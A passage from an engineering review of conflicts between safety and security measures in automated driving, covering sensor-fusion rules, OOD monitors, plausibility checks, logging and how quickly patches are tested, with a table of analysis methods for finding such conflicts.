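| at least two of three sensors report it | 3 in 10,000 | 2 in 100 | 3 in 1 million | 2 in 1,000 |

Only the three-sensor rule withstands both attacks, and it also handles accidental failures well. It needs another sensor, however, and still fails if one cause defeats two of the three.

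*Characterization and Mitigation of Insufficiencies in Automated Driving Systems* (Fu, Seemann and colleagues, 2024) describes a published design that follows the rule in the first row. Its planner uses only space that two separate perception channels both mark as free. This reduces the risk of driving into something, but an attacker who makes one channel detect a false obstacle can make the planner treat the road as blocked.

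Fu and colleagues propose switching between whole driving systems instead. They ran three of them (Apollo, Autoware.Auto and openpilot) through the same simulated scenario and concluded that switching to another system at the right moment, even a less advanced one, can make up for an insufficiency. They rule out a simple majority vote because the systems' outputs differ even when nothing is wrong. In their design, the systems evaluate one another's planned paths and models of the surroundings, and an arbiter gives control to the one least likely to be wrong.

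This should help with accidents, since the three systems have different weaknesses. But an attacker might try to make the best system look unreliable, so that the car hands control to one that is easier to fool. Nobody appears to have tested this attack on the design, and Fu and colleagues leave to future work even its ordinary evaluation in simulation and on the road.

### Monitors and plausibility checks

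An out-of-distribution (OOD) monitor is software that flags camera images unlike the training data. Pavlitska and colleagues recommend using one to guard against unfamiliar objects, whether they fell off a lorry or an attacker placed them. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) stresses that OOD detection is only part of the necessary monitoring, which should also cover the sensors, the flow of data, and the network's response time and outputs.

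Insufficiencies are worth monitoring as well as faults. Fu and colleagues analysed more than 2,500 cases from 2021 in which automated driving ended early during tests in California, and found that insufficiencies caused five times as many of them as system faults did.

*Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) evaluates monitors both by the perception errors they miss and by their unnecessary interventions, which make the perception system less available. At 20 frames per second, a camera records 72,000 frames an hour, so a monitor that wrongly flags 1 frame in 10,000 raises about seven false alarms an hour. Engineers can suppress most of these isolated errors by requiring, say, ten flagged frames in a row before the system intervenes. But an attacker can still easily trigger an unnecessary intervention by keeping a strange object in view for half a second.

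An attacker who wants to hide an obstacle has to fool the detector without alerting the monitor, which is harder than fooling the detector alone, so here the monitor helps both safety and security. But the monitor makes it easier for an attacker to stop the car, because the object no longer has to resemble anything in particular and only has to look unusual. This conflict between safety and security is mild if the car responds to an alarm by slowing down, but serious if it stops in its lane.

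Most of the evidence concerns attacks on the driving software rather than the monitor. *AD²* (2026) tests end-to-end driving systems against an attacker who manipulates their visual input without access to their internals. The tests run in closed loop, meaning that the car's movements change its next images. The paper also proposes a fast attack detector. Any such detector also needs testing against attackers who know about it and design their input to evade it, because a detection rate measured without them may greatly overstate the protection.

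Plausibility checks raise the same problem in reverse. Pavlitska and colleagues set the security goal of rejecting implausible inputs. But if the car deletes every object that fails the check, an attacker can hide a real obstacle by making it look implausible. Accidents can also happen this way without an attacker. The software in the Uber test car that killed Elaine Herzberg was not designed to account for pedestrians away from a crossing. A safer rule would be to delete an implausible object only when another sensor confirms that the space is empty, and otherwise to slow down.

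### What logs and displays reveal

Pavlitska and colleagues recommend logging and explanation tools so that investigators can trace errors by seeing what the network reported and why. The same information can help an attacker. An attacker who sees the confidence score fall from 0.9 to 0.7 knows that a failed attempt went in the right direction, but would learn little from seeing only whether the car recognised the sign.

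Fu and colleagues showed that an outsider can find weaknesses in perception software without access to any log. They watched more than ten hours of public road-test videos in which a screen inside the car displayed what the software had recognised. By comparing the screen with the street, they compiled a list of insufficiencies, including traffic lights that the software had overlooked. They wanted to improve safety, but an attacker could compile the same list.

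Passengers and safety drivers use the screen to notice errors, so hiding it would be a poor response. Manufacturers can instead keep the screen but store confidence scores and heatmaps in encrypted logs that accident investigators can read. This mostly removes the conflict between safety and security, provided that the manufacturer releases the logs after a crash.

### Patching quickly or testing thoroughly

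The safety team's tests of a retrained network delay the security team's repair, but the PaniCar study shows why they matter. After Feldman and colleagues retrained YOLO on night-time images with artificial lights added, its average confidence on the videos of real emergency vehicles rose slightly, and the share of its detections above 0.5 rose from 51 to 89 per cent. However, the share above 0.7 fell from 33 to 1 per cent. A manufacturer that used a threshold of 0.7 and looked only at the average would have released an update that left the car barely able to detect emergency vehicles. Adversarial training may similarly make the car's perception worse in fog.

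Showing that a patch meets a target of one hazardous error per million kilometres requires three million kilometres of driving. A test fleet of 100 cars that each cover 500 kilometres a day needs 60 days to drive that far, and the attack keeps working in the meantime. The copula study does not capture this conflict between testing and speed, because its model assumes that patches have no side effects, which makes an earlier patch always better in the model.

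In an invented example, a patch lowers the miss rate under attack from 40 to 4 per cent but causes one additional miss in every 100,000 ordinary approaches. If all misses count equally, the patch is worthwhile if attackers affect more than about 1 approach in 36,000. However, the additional misses are hard to measure. If the detector ordinarily misses 5 obstacles in 10,000, engineers would need about 80 million approaches with each version to detect such a small change reliably. They need fewer if they run both versions on the same recordings and examine only the cases where the results differ.

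A manufacturer can avoid both an untested patch and an open weakness by switching off the function in the conditions where it fails, which requires no change to the network. California's ban on freeway driving for Waymo is one such restriction. The DMV imposed it because the construction-zone incidents had recurred after Waymo's earlier corrective actions, and it will review the ban once Waymo provides evidence that the cars can detect and respond to such zones. Meanwhile, Waymo is continuing freeway tests with specialists behind the wheel. Fu and colleagues cite a warning that restrictions may make an automated system less usable. An attacker could exploit that too, since publishing a convincing attack might force a whole fleet off the freeway.

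Safety engineers also want to be able to return quickly to the last validated version if an update goes wrong. Security engineers often block old versions so that nobody can reinstall a known weakness. A manufacturer can satisfy both by allowing the older version to be reinstalled only with its authorisation and only if the affected function is restricted.

### Finding the conflicts before release

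Engineers use HARA and TARA to choose safeguards, so the first round of analysis usually doesn't include the safeguards. To find a conflict, engineers have to repeat the analysis with each safeguard included in the system. The table shows which method best suits that second round.

| Safeguard | Relation between the domains | Method that would reveal the conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Lower detection threshold | Reinforcement for hidden objects, antagonism for false ones | STPA, because needless braking and a failure to brake both depend on the same threshold |
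| Fallback stop | Antagonism | STPA, with "stop" as a control action that can come at the wrong time or last too long |
| Sensor fusion | Depends on the rule | Attack-fault trees, because an AND gate for missed obstacles becomes an OR gate for false ones |
| Monitor or plausibility check | Reinforcement if the car slows, antagonism if it stops or deletes the object | The joint workflow of Pavlitska and colleagues, if the monitor is part of the item |
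| Logs and displays | Mostly reinforcement, with a cost in confidentiality | TARA, because STPA can overlook information that plays no part in control |
| Network update | Antagonism while testing lasts | Linked safety and security records, with a Bayesian network to estimate the size of the trade-off |

A merged diagram may not reveal conflicts between safety and security. Kolb and colleagues discuss a type of fault tree that treats attacks and failures as the same kind of event. Engineers can use their existing software with it, but the tree can no longer show that a measure reduces one but increases the other. In the cone example, such a tree might contain the single event "car stops for a cone", even though stopping is right beside road workers and wrong when a protester put the cone there.
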